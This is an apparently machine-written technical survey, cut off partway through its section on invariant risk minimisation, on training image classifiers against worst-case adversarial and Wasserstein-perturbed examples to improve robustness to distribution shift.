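# Adversarial examples as hard training environments for out-of-distribution robustness

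## Distribution shift, training environments and adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. Security researchers study these inputs as attacks. Other researchers train models on them to improve out-of-distribution (OOD) robustness, which is the ability to handle data unlike the training data. The idea is that a change that raises a model's error without changing the right answer can stand in for unfamiliar conditions that nobody has recorded yet.

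### A digit reader on unfamiliar digits

MNIST is a standard collection of handwritten digits, each alone in a small, clean greyscale picture. SVHN consists of photographs of house numbers. The task in both is to name the digit, from 0 to 9, but the pictures are very different. *Maximizing Information in Domain-Invariant Representation Improves Transfer Learning* (2023) notes that the SVHN digits are shaped quite differently from handwritten ones, that one image may contain several digits, and that the backgrounds are often blurry.

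Volpi, Namkoong and colleagues (2018), in *Generalizing to Unseen Domains via Adversarial Data Augmentation*, trained a small neural network on 10,000 MNIST digits and tested it on SVHN. It classified 28.3% of the images correctly, compared with about 10% for random guessing. They resized all the images to the same dimensions and gave the greyscale ones three colour channels, so differences in image format do not explain the failure. Qiao, Zhao and Peng (2020), in *Learning to Learn Single Domain Generalization*, repeated the experiment and measured 27.83%.

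Accuracy drops further the more the new pictures differ from the training pictures. On USPS, a set of handwritten digits that closely resembles MNIST, Volpi and colleagues' network scored 78.9%. It scored 54.8% on MNIST digits pasted over colourful backgrounds and 40.6% on computer-generated digits.

### Shift, environments and ordinary training

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes this in terms of environments. An environment, or domain, is a source of data with its own distribution, such as MNIST, SVHN or one hospital's scans. P(X, Y | e) is the probability of an input X with label Y in environment e. There is a distribution shift whenever P(X, Y | training environment) differs from P(X, Y | test environment). A natural shift is one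 that arises in the world, from new cameras, places or styles, rather than from a computed change to the input.

Ordinary training, known as empirical risk minimisation (ERM), does not account for distribution shift. It takes a set of labelled examples, computes the model's loss on each (a number that grows as the prediction gets worse), and adjusts the model to make the average loss as low as possible. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) explains why this usually works. With enough examples, the average loss on the training sample approaches the average loss on the whole distribution it was drawn from, so lowering the first lowers the second. The argument applies only when the test data come from that same distribution. If a model is trained on MNIST and tested on SVHN, a million more MNIST digits would only give a more precise estimate of its average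 loss on MNIST, not on SVHN.

Tamang and colleagues also describe how models trained by ERM often pick up spurious features, which go with the label in the training data but do not determine it. The usual example is the background of a photograph. If most of the cows in a training set stand on grass, green in the lower part of the image is a simple and fairly accurate sign of a cow, but it fails when the cow is on a beach.

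The digit experiment is a case of single-source domain generalisation, where a model is trained on one environment and tested on unseen ones. Qiao and colleagues distinguish it from two easier problems. In domain adaptation, the developer has at least some data from the target environment, with or without labels. In ordinary domain generalisation, the target is unknown but there are several training environments, so a learning method can compare them and favour whatever holds in all of them. With only one environment, there is nothing to compare, so the developer has to create any additional variety.

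### Two types of shift

Distribution shifts can hurt a model in different ways. *OoD-Bench* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2021) separates two types of shift, a distinction that is now common.

*Diversity shift* means that new feature values appear at test time. For example, a classifier trained on photographs may be tested on pencil sketches, whose line textures appeared in no training image. *Correlation shift* means that the same feature values appear at test time but have a different relation to the label. The standard example is Colored MNIST, in which the digits are red or green and colour is strongly correlated with the label during training. This correlation is reversed at test time, so a model that learned to predict the label from colour makes errors even though it saw both colours in training.

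Ye and colleagues also define how much of each type separates two environments. Let z stand for the features that do not determine the label, p for their probability in the training environment and q for their probability in the test environment. Split the possible values of z into a set 𝒮, which occurs in only one of the two environments, and a set 𝒯, which occurs in both. Then

$$D_{\mathrm{div}} = \frac{1}{2}\int_{\mathcal S} |p(z)-q(z)|\,dz, \qquad D_{\mathrm{cor}} = \frac{1}{2}\int_{\mathcal T}\sqrt{p(z)\,q(z)}\,\sum_{y}|p(y\mid z)-q(y\mid z)|\,dz.$$

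The first quantity adds up the probability of unshared values. The second measures, for each shared value, how much the distribution of the label y given that value differs between the two distributions; the square root gives very rare values little weight. Both run from 0 to 1. When Ye and colleagues estimated them for existing test collections, one type of shift dominated in most of them. Other cases were mixed or less obvious. ImageNet-V2 is a second version of the test photographs for ImageNet (a large collection of labelled photographs). It looks nearly indistinguishable from the original, yet the estimate showed a non-trivial correlation shift between them.

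*Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) describes diversity shift as a generalisation of the older notion of covariate shift, in which the distribution of inputs changes but the probability of each label given the input stays the same. Correlation shift comes from a hidden variable that affects both the label and some of the features.

Distinguishing diversity shift from correlation shift is useful in practice because remedies rarely help with both. Ye and colleagues compared ERM with specialised training methods, and most of those methods beat ERM on at most one type of shift. Even then, the gains could be small. Across four collections dominated by diversity shift, ERM averaged 70.5% and the best specialised method 71.1%. ERM is therefore a hard baseline for new methods to beat, and better results on an unfamiliar image style, such as sketches, are poor evidence that a method will cope when the link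 between colour and label is reversed.

### Evasion, poisoning and adversarial examples

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, sorts attacks on machine-learning models partly by when they happen. In a poisoning attack, the attacker tampers with training, for instance by inserting or modifying training examples. In an evasion attack, the attacker alters an input while the trained model is in use. The altered input is an adversarial example if it stays close to the original and a person still sees the original class, but the model's answer changes.

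Researchers had shown by 2004 that they could evade spam filters. In 2013 two groups independently found an effective way to use a model's own gradients to construct inputs that fool it. One of the groups showed that this worked on neural networks for images and coined the term "adversarial example". Later attacks used physical objects, such as black and white stickers that make a classifier misread a road sign.

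Developers alter training inputs to lower the model's error on later data. This differs from poisoning in who alters the examples and why, though both put altered examples into the training set.

### Adversarial training

The best-known defence against evasion is adversarial training: computing adversarial examples against the current model and training on them with their correct labels. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a single objective:

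$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal D}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

Here x is an input (for an image, a list of pixel values), y is its label, and 𝒟 is the distribution that the pairs (x, y) come from. The model's adjustable parameters are θ, and the loss is L. The adversary adds a perturbation δ to x, chosen from the perturbation set S, which contains all the changes the adversary may make. The symbol 𝔼 means the average over pairs.

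The inner maximum is the attack, which finds the permitted change δ that makes the model do worst on a given input x. The outer minimum is the training, which chooses parameters that keep the loss low even after the attack. If δ is fixed at zero, the formula reduces to the quantity that ERM approximates with its sample average. The formula always uses the original label y, and whether that label still fits x + δ depends on the choice of S. Mądry and colleagues chose a set in which no pixel may change by more than a small fixed amount.

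Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so practitioners search for it by projected gradient ascent. The search starts at the input, or at a random point near it within the permitted set. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which shows whether making each pixel lighter or darker would increase the loss, and moves every pixel a small step in the direction that increases it. If the step leaves the permitted set, the projection moves the image back to the nearest permitted point. The search then repeats these steps. After it has run on a batch of inputs, an ordinary training step updates the model on the altered batch. The next search runs against the updated model, so the adversarial examples keep changing during training.

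To test how good this search is, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The end points were far apart, but their losses were very similar, with no extreme outliers. This is decent evidence that gradient methods will not find a much worse point nearby, though it does not rule out an isolated one. Under the strongest attacks the team tried, their adversarially trained networks kept an accuracy of more than 89% on MNIST and 46% on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. According to NIST, adversarial training usually reduces accuracy on unaltered data and requires much more computation.

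As a security measure, the objective has a clear meaning because no attack within S succeeds if the worst loss over S is small. It gives no guarantee outside S, and a photographed house number is far outside any small pixel budget around an MNIST digit. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) makes a related distinction between adversarial robustness, which is worst-case performance under small changes fitted to one particular classifier, and corruption robustness, which is average performance under changes such as blur and snow that don't depend on the classifier. A model could do well on one and badly on the other, so whether training for the worst case also improves performance on shifts that no attacker designed is an empirical question.

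### Augmentation and the label-preserving assumption

Data augmentation is a much older way to add variety, and it takes fewer resources. The developer adds altered copies of the training inputs and gives each copy the label of its original. Cropping and mirroring are the standard alterations for photographs.

All augmentation assumes, usually implicitly, that the change is label-preserving, meaning that the altered input has the same correct label as the original. Whether this is true depends on both the task and the change. A dog turned upside down is still a dog, but a 6 turned upside down is a 9, so the same rotation that is harmless for dogs would train a digit classifier on wrong labels. The strength of the change matters too. Hendrycks and Dietterich remark that fog often obscures an object's class more than a change of brightness does. If the fog is thick enough, there is no correct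 label left to preserve.

With random augmentation, a person picks a transformation and can look at some samples to see whether the labels still fit. An adversarial search picks the allowed change that raises the loss most, and one effective way to raise the loss on a picture of a 3 is to make it look more like an 8. This kind of concept change, where the correct label changes but the stored label stays the same, is the main known hazard of the approach.

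### The attacker's search as a source of environments

The proposal is to create a new training environment from the only one available by running the attacker's search on its inputs. The search can make visible changes, because it is limited by some measure of change in meaning rather than by a tiny pixel budget. The altered inputs keep their original labels and are treated as data from a new environment on which the current model does badly. The model is trained on them alongside the original data, and the search can then be repeated against the improved model. Volpi and colleagues describe the altered inputs as examples from a "fictitious" target domain that is "hard" for the current model, and they derive the procedure from a worst-case problem over whole distributions. The search generates environments that nobody had to collect and targets the model's current weaknesses. So far it is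 only a hope that these weaknesses overlap with the ones the real world will expose.

### The recurring test collections

Experiments on this idea return again and again to a few sets of images.

- **The digit sets.** Models train on MNIST and face four others: SVHN; USPS; SYN, which holds synthetic digits; and MNIST-M, whose makers blended MNIST digits over patches cut from colour photographs.
- **PACS.** This set comes from Li, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *Deeper, Broader and Artier Domain Generalization*, and has 9,991 images of seven classes (dog, elephant, giraffe, guitar, horse, house, person) in four styles: photo, art painting, cartoon and sketch.
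- **CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C.** Hendrycks and Dietterich made these by applying noise, blur, weather effects and digital distortions to the test images of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. ImageNet-C has 15 types of corruption at five levels of severity, 75 in all; experiments on CIFAR-10-C often use 19 types.

Li and colleagues built PACS because they found the earlier collections too easy. The domains in those collections differed mainly in camera or composition, and a plain deep network already did well on them. They also wanted a case where generalizing across styles was needed in practice, since photographs are plentiful but sketches and particular styles of art are scarce. The usual protocol, described in the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), is to train on three of the four styles and test on the fourth. Single-source experiments use one style for training and the other three for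 testing, which is much harder.

The corruption sets have the advantage of graded severity. Qiao and colleagues found that ERM's accuracy on CIFAR-10-C fell steadily from 87.8% at the mildest level to 56.1% at the most severe. Hendrycks and Dietterich intended the corruptions only for testing and discouraged training on them, because testing a model on corruptions it has already seen shows little about how it would handle new ones.

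Results on some of these datasets are stronger evidence than results on others. Programs added the fog in ImageNet-C and the backgrounds in MNIST-M, so neither is strictly a natural shift, and a method that computes changes to pixels may handle them more easily than a change of scene. SVHN and the sketches in PACS are closer to what a deployed model would encounter. But PACS and the digit datasets mostly test diversity shift, so good results on them don't show how a method performs when a familiar feature's relationship to the label changes.

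## Theory: training against the worst nearby distribution

Where ERM minimises the average loss on one distribution, distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) minimises it on the worst distribution in a stated set, called the ambiguity set. When the set contains every distribution P within a distance ρ of the source distribution P₀, the problem is

$$\min_{\theta}\; \sup_{P:\,D(P,P_0)\le\rho}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\big[L(\theta,x,y)\big]$$

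Here D is a distance between distributions, and "sup" means the largest value the expression can reach or approach. Each P in the set is a candidate environment. The inner maximization finds the environment where the current model does worst, and the outer minimization trains the model to do better there.

Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, built a training method on this problem to defend models against small attacks. Volpi, Namkoong, Duchi and colleagues then adapted the method to unseen environments, keeping most of the mathematics and mainly changing how to measure distance.

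### The cost of moving probability

Both groups use a Wasserstein distance. Think of a distribution as a heap of sand spread over all possible labelled inputs, and choose a cost c for carrying one unit of sand from one labelled input to another. The distance between two distributions is then the bill for the cheapest way of turning one heap into the other:

$$W_c(P,P_0)=\inf_{M\in\Pi(P,P_0)}\mathbb{E}_{M}\big[c\big((x,y),(x',y')\big)\big]$$

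Π(P, P₀) is the set of all transport plans between the two heaps, and "inf" is like "sup" but for the smallest value. In a dataset of 1,000 equally weighted digits, altering one digit at a cost of 5 moves the dataset by at most 5/1,000 = 0.005.

Many DRO methods use other distances, such as the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which compare the probabilities that two distributions give to the same points. Sinha and colleagues note that these distances work well when the set of possible inputs stays fixed. With them, an adversary can make rare training examples common but can't add new ones, so it can't produce a coloured house number from a dataset of white-on-black digits. A Wasserstein ambiguity set also includes distributions over images that never occurred in training.

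For classification, Sinha and colleagues set the cost to

$$c\big((x,y),(x',y')\big)=\|x-x'\|_2^2+\infty\cdot\mathbf{1}\{y\ne y'\}$$

The last term is zero when the labels agree and infinite when they differ. If a plan changes the label with any positive probability, the average of this term is infinite, which exceeds every finite ρ. The adversary can therefore change the image but not its label.

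The adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, which caps the change to each image at a fixed amount, is a limiting case of the same problem. *Fundamental Tradeoffs in Distributionally Adversarial Training* (Mehrabi, Javanmard and colleagues, 2021) shows that it corresponds to a Wasserstein distance of infinite order. That distance measures only the largest move in the plan, while the distance above measures the average move. When only the average move is limited, the adversary can leave most digits alone and move a few a long way.

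### From a budget to a price

Nobody can search directly over all distributions within ρ of P₀. Sinha and colleagues therefore drop the hard budget and charge a price γ for each unit of distance. The adversary now maximises the loss minus the bill, and the problem splits up:

$$\sup_P\big\{\mathbb{E}_P[L]-\gamma W_c(P,P_0)\big\}=\mathbb{E}_{P_0}\big[\phi_\gamma(\theta;x_0,y_0)\big],$$

$$\phi_\gamma(\theta;x_0,y_0)=\sup_x\big\{L(\theta,x,y_0)-\gamma\,c\big((x,y_0),(x_0,y_0)\big)\big\}$$

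The function φ is the *robust surrogate loss*. Once the shared budget is removed, moving one example no longer limits how far the others can move, so the search over distributions becomes a separate search for each training example. Each search looks for the point where the loss, minus the penalty for moving the example there, is highest. We can use gradient ascent to try to find that point.

The penalty form is still tied to the original problem, because the worst loss within distance ρ equals the minimum of γρ + 𝔼[φ] over all γ ≥ 0. A larger penalty γ therefore corresponds to a smaller radius ρ. A developer who fixes γ no longer sets ρ directly and finds out afterwards how far the examples moved.

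A large penalty weight γ also makes the worst point easier to find. Suppose the gradient of the loss changes by at most β per unit of distance, and the penalty subtracted from the loss is γ times half the squared distance. If γ is greater than β, the penalty term curves downwards faster than the loss can curve upwards, so the inner problem has a single peak, which gradient ascent will find. Sinha and colleagues used smooth activation functions to get this property, because finding the worst point is NP-hard for networks built from the common ReLU units, which have a kink at zero. In their MNIST experiment, the inner problem had the required curvature for 98% of the training digits. Their method took 5 to 10 times as long as ERM, similar to other adversarial training methods.

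### Measuring distance in the last hidden layer

A squared pixel distance suits a defence against attacks that people can't see, but it suits new environments badly. Colouring a greyscale digit changes thousands of pixel values and leaves the digit the same. Volpi and colleagues wanted such changes to be cheap. They write g(x) for the output of the network's last hidden layer, the list of numbers from which the final layer computes its prediction, and use the cost

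$$c_\theta\big((x,y),(x',y')\big)=\tfrac12\|g(x)-g(x')\|_2^2+\infty\cdot\mathbf{1}\{y\ne y'\}$$

They call this feature space the semantic space because earlier work found that distances in the learned representations of large networks typically track differences in meaning. This is an empirical regularity that the derivation does not guarantee.

The loss and the distance both depend on the image only through its features g(x), so a pixel change that leaves g(x) the same affects neither. The search can raise the loss only by changing the features, and the distance measures only that change, so the pixels themselves can change by any amount. The distance also depends on θ, so the ambiguity set changes shape as the network learns.

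### The algorithm

Volpi and colleagues alternate between training the model and extending the dataset. With the settings of their digit experiment, the steps are:

1. Train the network for 100 steps on the current dataset, in batches of 32.
2. Draw n examples at random from the dataset, where n is its original size (10,000 digits).
3. Hold the network fixed and change each drawn image by 15 steps of gradient ascent on its pixels, x ← x + η∇ₓ{L(θ, x, y) − γc_θ}, where η is the step size and c_θ is the cost of moving from the drawn image to x.
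4. Give each altered image the label of the image it came from, and add it to the dataset. Remove nothing.
5. Repeat steps 1 to 4 for K rounds, then train on the enlarged dataset to the end.

Two rounds increase the number of images from 10,000 to 30,000. Later rounds can start from images that earlier rounds altered, so a digit may change more than it would in a single search. This is intentional, because a large ρ is hard to handle in one step. The procedure instead covers the distance in small stages, each against an updated model.

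### A one-feature example

Take a classifier with one feature z and weight 2. For an example with label +1, the logistic loss is log(1 + e^(−2z)). The example starts at z = 1, where the model gives the correct label a probability of 88% and the loss is 0.127. With γ = 2, the search maximises

$$\log\big(1+e^{-2z}\big)-\tfrac{2}{2}(z-1)^2$$

At the start the penalty is zero and the slope of the loss is −0.238, so decreasing z raises the loss. Gradient ascent with a step size of 0.5 moves z from 1 to 0.881, then 0.853, then 0.846, and settles at about 0.84. The penalty gets steeper as z moves away from 1, and the search stops where its slope balances the slope of the loss. At that point the loss is 0.170 and the penalty is 0.024, so the surrogate loss is 0.145.

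Volpi and colleagues also give a formula that approximates the end point without a search:

$$\hat z=z_0+\frac1\gamma\Big(I-\frac1\gamma\nabla^2_{zz}L\Big)^{-1}\nabla_z L$$

This is a regularised Newton step, a standard optimisation method that uses both the slope and the curvature of a function. The curvature of the loss at z = 1 is 0.420, so the formula gives 1 − 0.119/0.790, or 0.85. With thousands of features, the formula requires solving a large system of equations, and the gradient steps on the image approximate the answer with less computation.

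The price determines how far the example goes:

| γ | End point z | Probability of the stored label | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.975 | 87.5% | 0.133 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 84.4% | 0.170 |
| 1 | 0 | 50% | 0.693 |
| 0.5 | −2.99 | 0.3% | 5.98 |

The largest curvature of this loss is 1, so γ = 1 is the threshold β from the theory. When γ is above 1, the example stays on its own side of the decision boundary at z = 0. When γ is 1, it stops on the boundary. When γ is 0.5, the example moves far past the boundary, to a point where the model is almost certain the label is −1, but the example keeps its label of +1.

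That last example is useful if z measures something the model should not rely on, such as the greyness of the background, because the developer wants examples with the opposite background and the same label. If z measures the shape of the digit, the algebra is the same, but the search produces a mislabelled example.

### The search as a penalty on the gradient

For large γ, the whole procedure has approximately the same effect as adding a penalty term to the ordinary loss. Near the starting point the loss rises at a rate given by its gradient. A move of length d in the steepest direction therefore gains d‖∇L‖ and costs γd²/2. The best length is ‖∇L‖/γ, which leaves a net gain of ‖∇L‖²/(2γ), so

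$$\phi_\gamma(\theta;z,y)=L(\theta;z,y)+\frac{1}{2\gamma}\big\|\nabla_z L(\theta;z,y)\big\|_2^2+O\Big(\frac1{\gamma^2}\Big)$$

Volpi and colleagues print 1/γ here instead of 1/(2γ), but their appendix shows that this is a slip. The proof gives bounds of 1/(2(γ + β)) and 1/(2(γ − β)) times the squared gradient, while the statement it is for, the theorem and the main text all omit the 2. The one-feature example confirms the correction. At γ = 10, the surrogate loss exceeds the ordinary loss by 0.0030, compared with 0.0028 from the formula with 1/(2γ) and 0.0057 from the one with 1/γ.

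A result that Mehrabi and colleagues quote from earlier work also supports the 1/(2γ) term. Under a hard budget, where the root-mean-square move may not exceed a small ε, the worst-case loss exceeds the average loss by about ε times the root-mean-square size of the gradient. Putting 1/(2γ) into the budget formula and choosing the best γ gives the same excess, while 1/γ would make it too large by a factor of √2. The error doubles the apparent strength of the penalty but doesn't affect the algorithm, which never uses the expansion.

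For the usual softmax classifier the penalty has a concrete meaning. The final layer holds one weight vector per class, θ_j, and the gradient of the loss is the difference between an average of these vectors, weighted by the predicted probabilities p_j, and the vector of the true class y:

$$\|\nabla_z L\|_2^2=\Big\|\theta_{y}-\sum_j p_j\,\theta_{j}\Big\|_2^2$$

If the model assigns nearly all the probability to the correct class, the average nearly equals θ_y and the penalty is close to zero. If it splits the probability between a 3 and an 8, the penalty is large unless the two weight vectors are close together. Ridge regularisation instead pulls all weights towards zero regardless of the example.

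This reading has limits. The theorems assume that some input exists for every possible list of feature values. Pixel values are bounded, so the features that images can produce are bounded too, and no practical image classifier meets this condition exactly. More importantly, the expansion behind the gradient penalty is accurate only when γ is large and the moves are small, but the method is meant to reach environments that look quite different. At γ = 0.5 in the example, the penalty formula predicts a gain of 0.057, but the true gain is 1.88.

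### How this differs from adversarial training as a defence

Volpi and colleagues use the same min-max form as Mądry and colleagues, but they want large changes instead of small ones, and they measure the size of a change in features instead of pixels. They also keep the altered images, whereas a defence usually computes new ones for each training step. The dataset therefore grows each round, and the final model trains on the original images and on examples that were hard for each of its earlier versions.

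Defence and augmentation also tolerate different failures. If the search misses the worst point, a better attacker may find it and defeat the defence. Augmentation can tolerate an inexact search because a second-best point can still be a useful training example. However, a defender can measure the result directly by running strong attacks, while Volpi and colleagues judge their model by its accuracy on environments not used in the search. A low worst-case loss doesn't help them if those environments lie outside the region it searches.

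How well the original method works depends on the intended size of the change. Sinha and colleagues report that it matched or beat other defences against imperceptible attacks but did worse against large ones. They also state that for small γ their method becomes a heuristic like the others, and augmentation for new environments operates mostly in that range.

### First tests on digits and street scenes

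In the digit experiment, Volpi and colleagues tried 44 settings, combining eleven values of γ, from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁴, with one to four rounds of search. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over repeated runs.

| Test set | ERM | γ = 1, one round | γ = 1, four rounds | Range over all 44 settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 28.3 | 28.4 | 33.5 | 28.4–34.6 |
| MNIST-M | 54.8 | 55.7 | 58.4 | 53.9–60.1 |
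| SYN | 40.6 | 41.8 | 44.1 | 40.5–45.0 |
| USPS | 78.9 | 77.8 | 76.8 | 75.8–78.8 |

With two or more rounds, every setting beat ERM on SVHN, MNIST-M and SYN. This is valuable because a developer without target data cannot tune γ. The gains are modest, though. A model that reads a third of house numbers correctly is still not accurate enough to be useful for that task, and after one round the gain on SVHN was often smaller than the variation between runs.

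On USPS, all 44 settings did worse than ERM. Volpi and colleagues explain that USPS is so similar to MNIST that a search for the worst case never explores its region. Theory suggests that small datasets are not the only cause of such drops in performance. Mehrabi and colleagues studied simple models with unlimited data and computing power, and found that lowering the worst-case loss over a Wasserstein set often raises the loss on the original distribution. They found no such conflict in one case, linear classification of two Gaussian clusters with moves measured by Euclidean distance.

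The results depend little on γ. After four rounds, accuracy on SVHN stayed between 30.4% and 34.6% as γ varied across ten orders of magnitude. In the theory, γ determines how far the examples move, but the search stops after 15 steps, so at the smallest values of γ the number of steps probably sets the distance instead. This insensitivity to γ makes the method easier to use, but it also makes the experiments weak evidence for the theory.

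Measuring distance in features gave better results on unseen sets than measuring it in pixels, with γ = 10⁴ and one round. The method also beat dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, and its benefit added to that of ridge regularisation. To avoid choosing a single γ, Volpi and colleagues trained seven models with different values and, for each test image, used the one with the most confident prediction. This raised accuracy further. They compared it with an equally large group of ERM models, so the gain doesn't come merely from having more models.

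They also compared their method with ADDA, a domain adaptation method that trains on unlabelled images from the target domain. ADDA was clearly better on USPS and slightly better on MNIST-M. It was worse on SYN, even though it had trained on SYN images, and it failed to converge on SVHN.

The second experiment used SYNTHIA, a collection of computer-rendered street scenes, and the task was to assign each pixel to a class such as road or building. Volpi and colleagues trained on one location in one condition (dawn, fog, night, spring or winter) and tested on other locations in all five. They used one round of search and γ = 1. They measured performance by mean intersection over union, which divides the overlap between the predicted and true regions of a class by the total area they cover, then averages over classes.

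Models trained on highway scenes improved in all 50 comparisons. The largest gains came when the highway scenes were at night, where scores went from 13.9 to 24.8 on a New York-like city at night and from 10.9 to 22.0 on the same city in winter. Volpi and colleagues attribute this to the worst-case search counteracting the strong bias towards dark scenes that models have after ordinary training at night.

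When trained on the New York-like city, the dawn model improved everywhere, but the spring model got worse in nine of ten comparisons, in one case falling from 27.0 to 21.9. A developer with only spring images from that city would have had no warning of this. SYNTHIA's fog and winter are also simulated, so they aren't natural shifts.

### What the guarantee covers

Sinha and colleagues prove a certificate for their method. If the loss is bounded, then with high probability, for every model θ, price γ and radius ρ at once,

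$$\sup_{P:\,W_c(P,P_0)\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_P[L]\;\le\;\gamma\rho+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\phi_\gamma(\theta;x_i,y_i)+\varepsilon_n$$

The left side is the worst loss over all distributions near the true source, which nobody can observe. The right side uses only the n training examples, apart from the error term ε_n, which shrinks as n grows and increases with model complexity. The statement is strong because it covers environments that no one has listed, provided they lie within ρ of the true source.

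The certificate is hard to apply to a shift like the one from MNIST to SVHN's photographed house numbers. Computing φ requires the true maximum of the inner problem, and gradient ascent is guaranteed to find it only when the penalty on distance is large. The error term can be so large that, as Sinha and colleagues acknowledge, the bound may be of no practical use where security is critical, and they left the term out when they plotted the certificate against measured losses. Volpi and colleagues have no such certificate for distances in a hidden layer that changes during training. Their theorems describe where the altered points go and how the surrogate loss behaves, and they call the iterative procedure heuristic. No one knows the distance from MNIST to SVHN before seeing SVHN, so no one can say in advance whether a given ρ is large enough to include it.

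Concept change is a deeper problem. The infinite cost doesn't prevent it, because that cost applies only when the stored labels differ. If a 3 is turned into an 8 but is still labelled "3", the cost is just the distance between the two feature vectors. The formula depends on the right answer staying the same, but no step of the algorithm checks that it does. The only protection is the feature distance, which comes from the same network whose mistakes the method is supposed to correct, so it may not match a person's judgement of what has changed.

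Sinha and colleagues report one experiment where altered examples can safely keep their original labels and another where keeping them is worrying. In a synthetic test, they placed one class inside a circle and the other outside it, and removed all the points near the boundary. An altered point that lands in this gap can keep its label without harm because there are no real examples there. Worst-case training moved the decision boundary outwards into the gap, away from the more common inner class. Their MNIST test had no such built-in gap. They altered an 8 just enough for their trained model to misclassify it as a 3, and noted that such errors looked reasonable to the human eye. This is a good sign for a defence, because the model fails only when the image has begun to look like a different digit, but in a training set the same image would still be labelled "8".

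### Learned transport maps

Sinha and colleagues search for each altered example separately, and recent work has identified three weaknesses in this approach. One is the penalty for moving an example. In *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training*, Abdollahpoorrostam, Cuturi and colleagues (2026) point out that a penalty high enough to guarantee a single peak keeps the altered examples so close to the originals that the method nearly reduces to ERM. It is also very hard to bound the relevant smoothness constant for a real network. Even for the simpler constant that limits how fast the output can change, upper bounds for AlexNet, an early image classifier, are on the order of a million.

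They also show that searching separately for each example's altered version can move the examples farther than necessary. Two examples can end up at points where swapping their destinations would shorten the total distance moved. The swap would produce the same altered dataset with less movement, so the original plan cannot have been the worst case. In an optimal plan, no reassignment of end points shortens the total distance, a property called cyclical monotonicity. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues enforce it in two ways. One alternates gradient ascent on a batch with an optimal reassignment of examples to end points. The other learns a transport map, a function T that takes any input to its altered version, using a type of neural network that has the property by construction. In tests on CIFAR-10 and on control tasks with uncertain physical parameters, the learned map gave the best robustness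 overall.

The remaining weakness is that separate searches produce altered versions of the training examples only. A new input needs a new search. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Worst-case generation via minimax optimization in Wasserstein space*, also replace the search over distributions with a search over maps:

$$\min_\theta\max_T\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P_0}\Big[L(\theta,T(x))-\frac{1}{2\lambda}\|T(x)-x\|^2\Big]$$

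Here λ works in the opposite direction to γ, so a larger λ allows larger moves. The algorithm has no inner loop. At each step it adjusts the altered examples slightly to raise the objective, adjusts the model slightly to lower it, and trains a separate network to reproduce the current pairs of original and altered examples. In a small regression test it needed 751 gradient evaluations, compared with 1,078 for the version with a full inner search. Its convergence theory covers large moves but guarantees only a stationary point, where small adjustments bring no improvement. For the inner search, the theory also relies on a condition that Cheng and colleagues call somewhat strong.

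Cheng, Zhu and Xie (2026), in *Generative Models for Decision-Making under Distributional Shift*, give an example that can be solved by hand. The data form a round Gaussian cloud in two dimensions, and the loss is the first coordinate. The slope of the loss is 1 everywhere, so the worst-case distribution is the same cloud shifted by λ along that coordinate. They also apply the idea to a portfolio of six exchange-traded funds, training on daily returns up to the end of 2024 and testing on those of 2025. Of four values of λ from 0.01 to 10, the second smallest, 0.1, gave the best results. Preparing for the most extreme scenarios therefore didn't work best in 2025, though four settings and one test period can't establish a rule.

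These papers mostly treat the worst-case distribution as a stress test to find where a system breaks, so extreme examples are welcome. Cheng and colleagues learned a map from 1,000 MNIST digits, working in the compressed code of an autoencoder, a network that reduces an image to a few numbers and reconstructs it from them. The map generalised well to new digits, but it had largely learned to turn one digit into another. The examples they display, chosen for the largest change in each class, deform smoothly and recognisably towards a different digit, and the classifier assigns them to the new class.

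## Theory: adversarial perturbations and learning across environments

A worst-case search around one dataset limits how far each image can move, but it applies the same limit to changes in background and changes in shape. With data from several environments, we can also compare how a feature relates to the label in each one, and the feature is probably spurious if that relation varies. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) uses this comparison, and its training penalty resembles the one implicit in adversarial training.

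### Features that work in every environment

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) uses photographs of cows and camels as an example. Suppose 80% of the cows stand on green pasture in one country's photographs and 90% in another's. Green is a sign of "cow" in both countries, but how strong a sign it is varies, while cows have the same shape everywhere. Pooling and shuffling the photographs destroys the information about what varies between countries and what stays the same.

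They also give a numerical example in which a cause X₁ produces Y with noise of variance σ², Y produces an effect X₂ with noise of variance 1, and the task is to predict Y. The best linear prediction from both variables gives X₁ the weight 1/(σ² + 1) and X₂ the weight σ²/(σ² + 1). If σ² is 10 in one environment and 20 in another, X₂ gets weights of 0.91 and 0.95, and the prediction fails badly wherever something else starts to influence X₂. Predicting from X₁ alone gives X₁ a weight of exactly 1 in both environments. Minimising the worst loss over the two environments doesn't find this rule, because it amounts to minimising a weighted average of their losses, which always gives X₂ most of the weight.

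IRM splits the model into a representation Φ, which computes features, and a classifier w, which predicts from them. It requires the same w to be the best possible classifier in every training environment:

$$\min_{\Phi,w}\sum_e R^e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w}R^e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\ \text{for every } e$$

R^e is the average loss in environment e. A representation that includes the background violates the constraint because the best weight on "green" differs between the two countries.

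### The practical penalty

The constraint contains a separate optimisation problem for each environment, which makes it very hard to solve. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore proposed a simpler version, IRMv1. It makes Φ the whole predictor, multiplies its output by a dummy number w fixed at 1, and penalises any environment where changing w would lower the loss:

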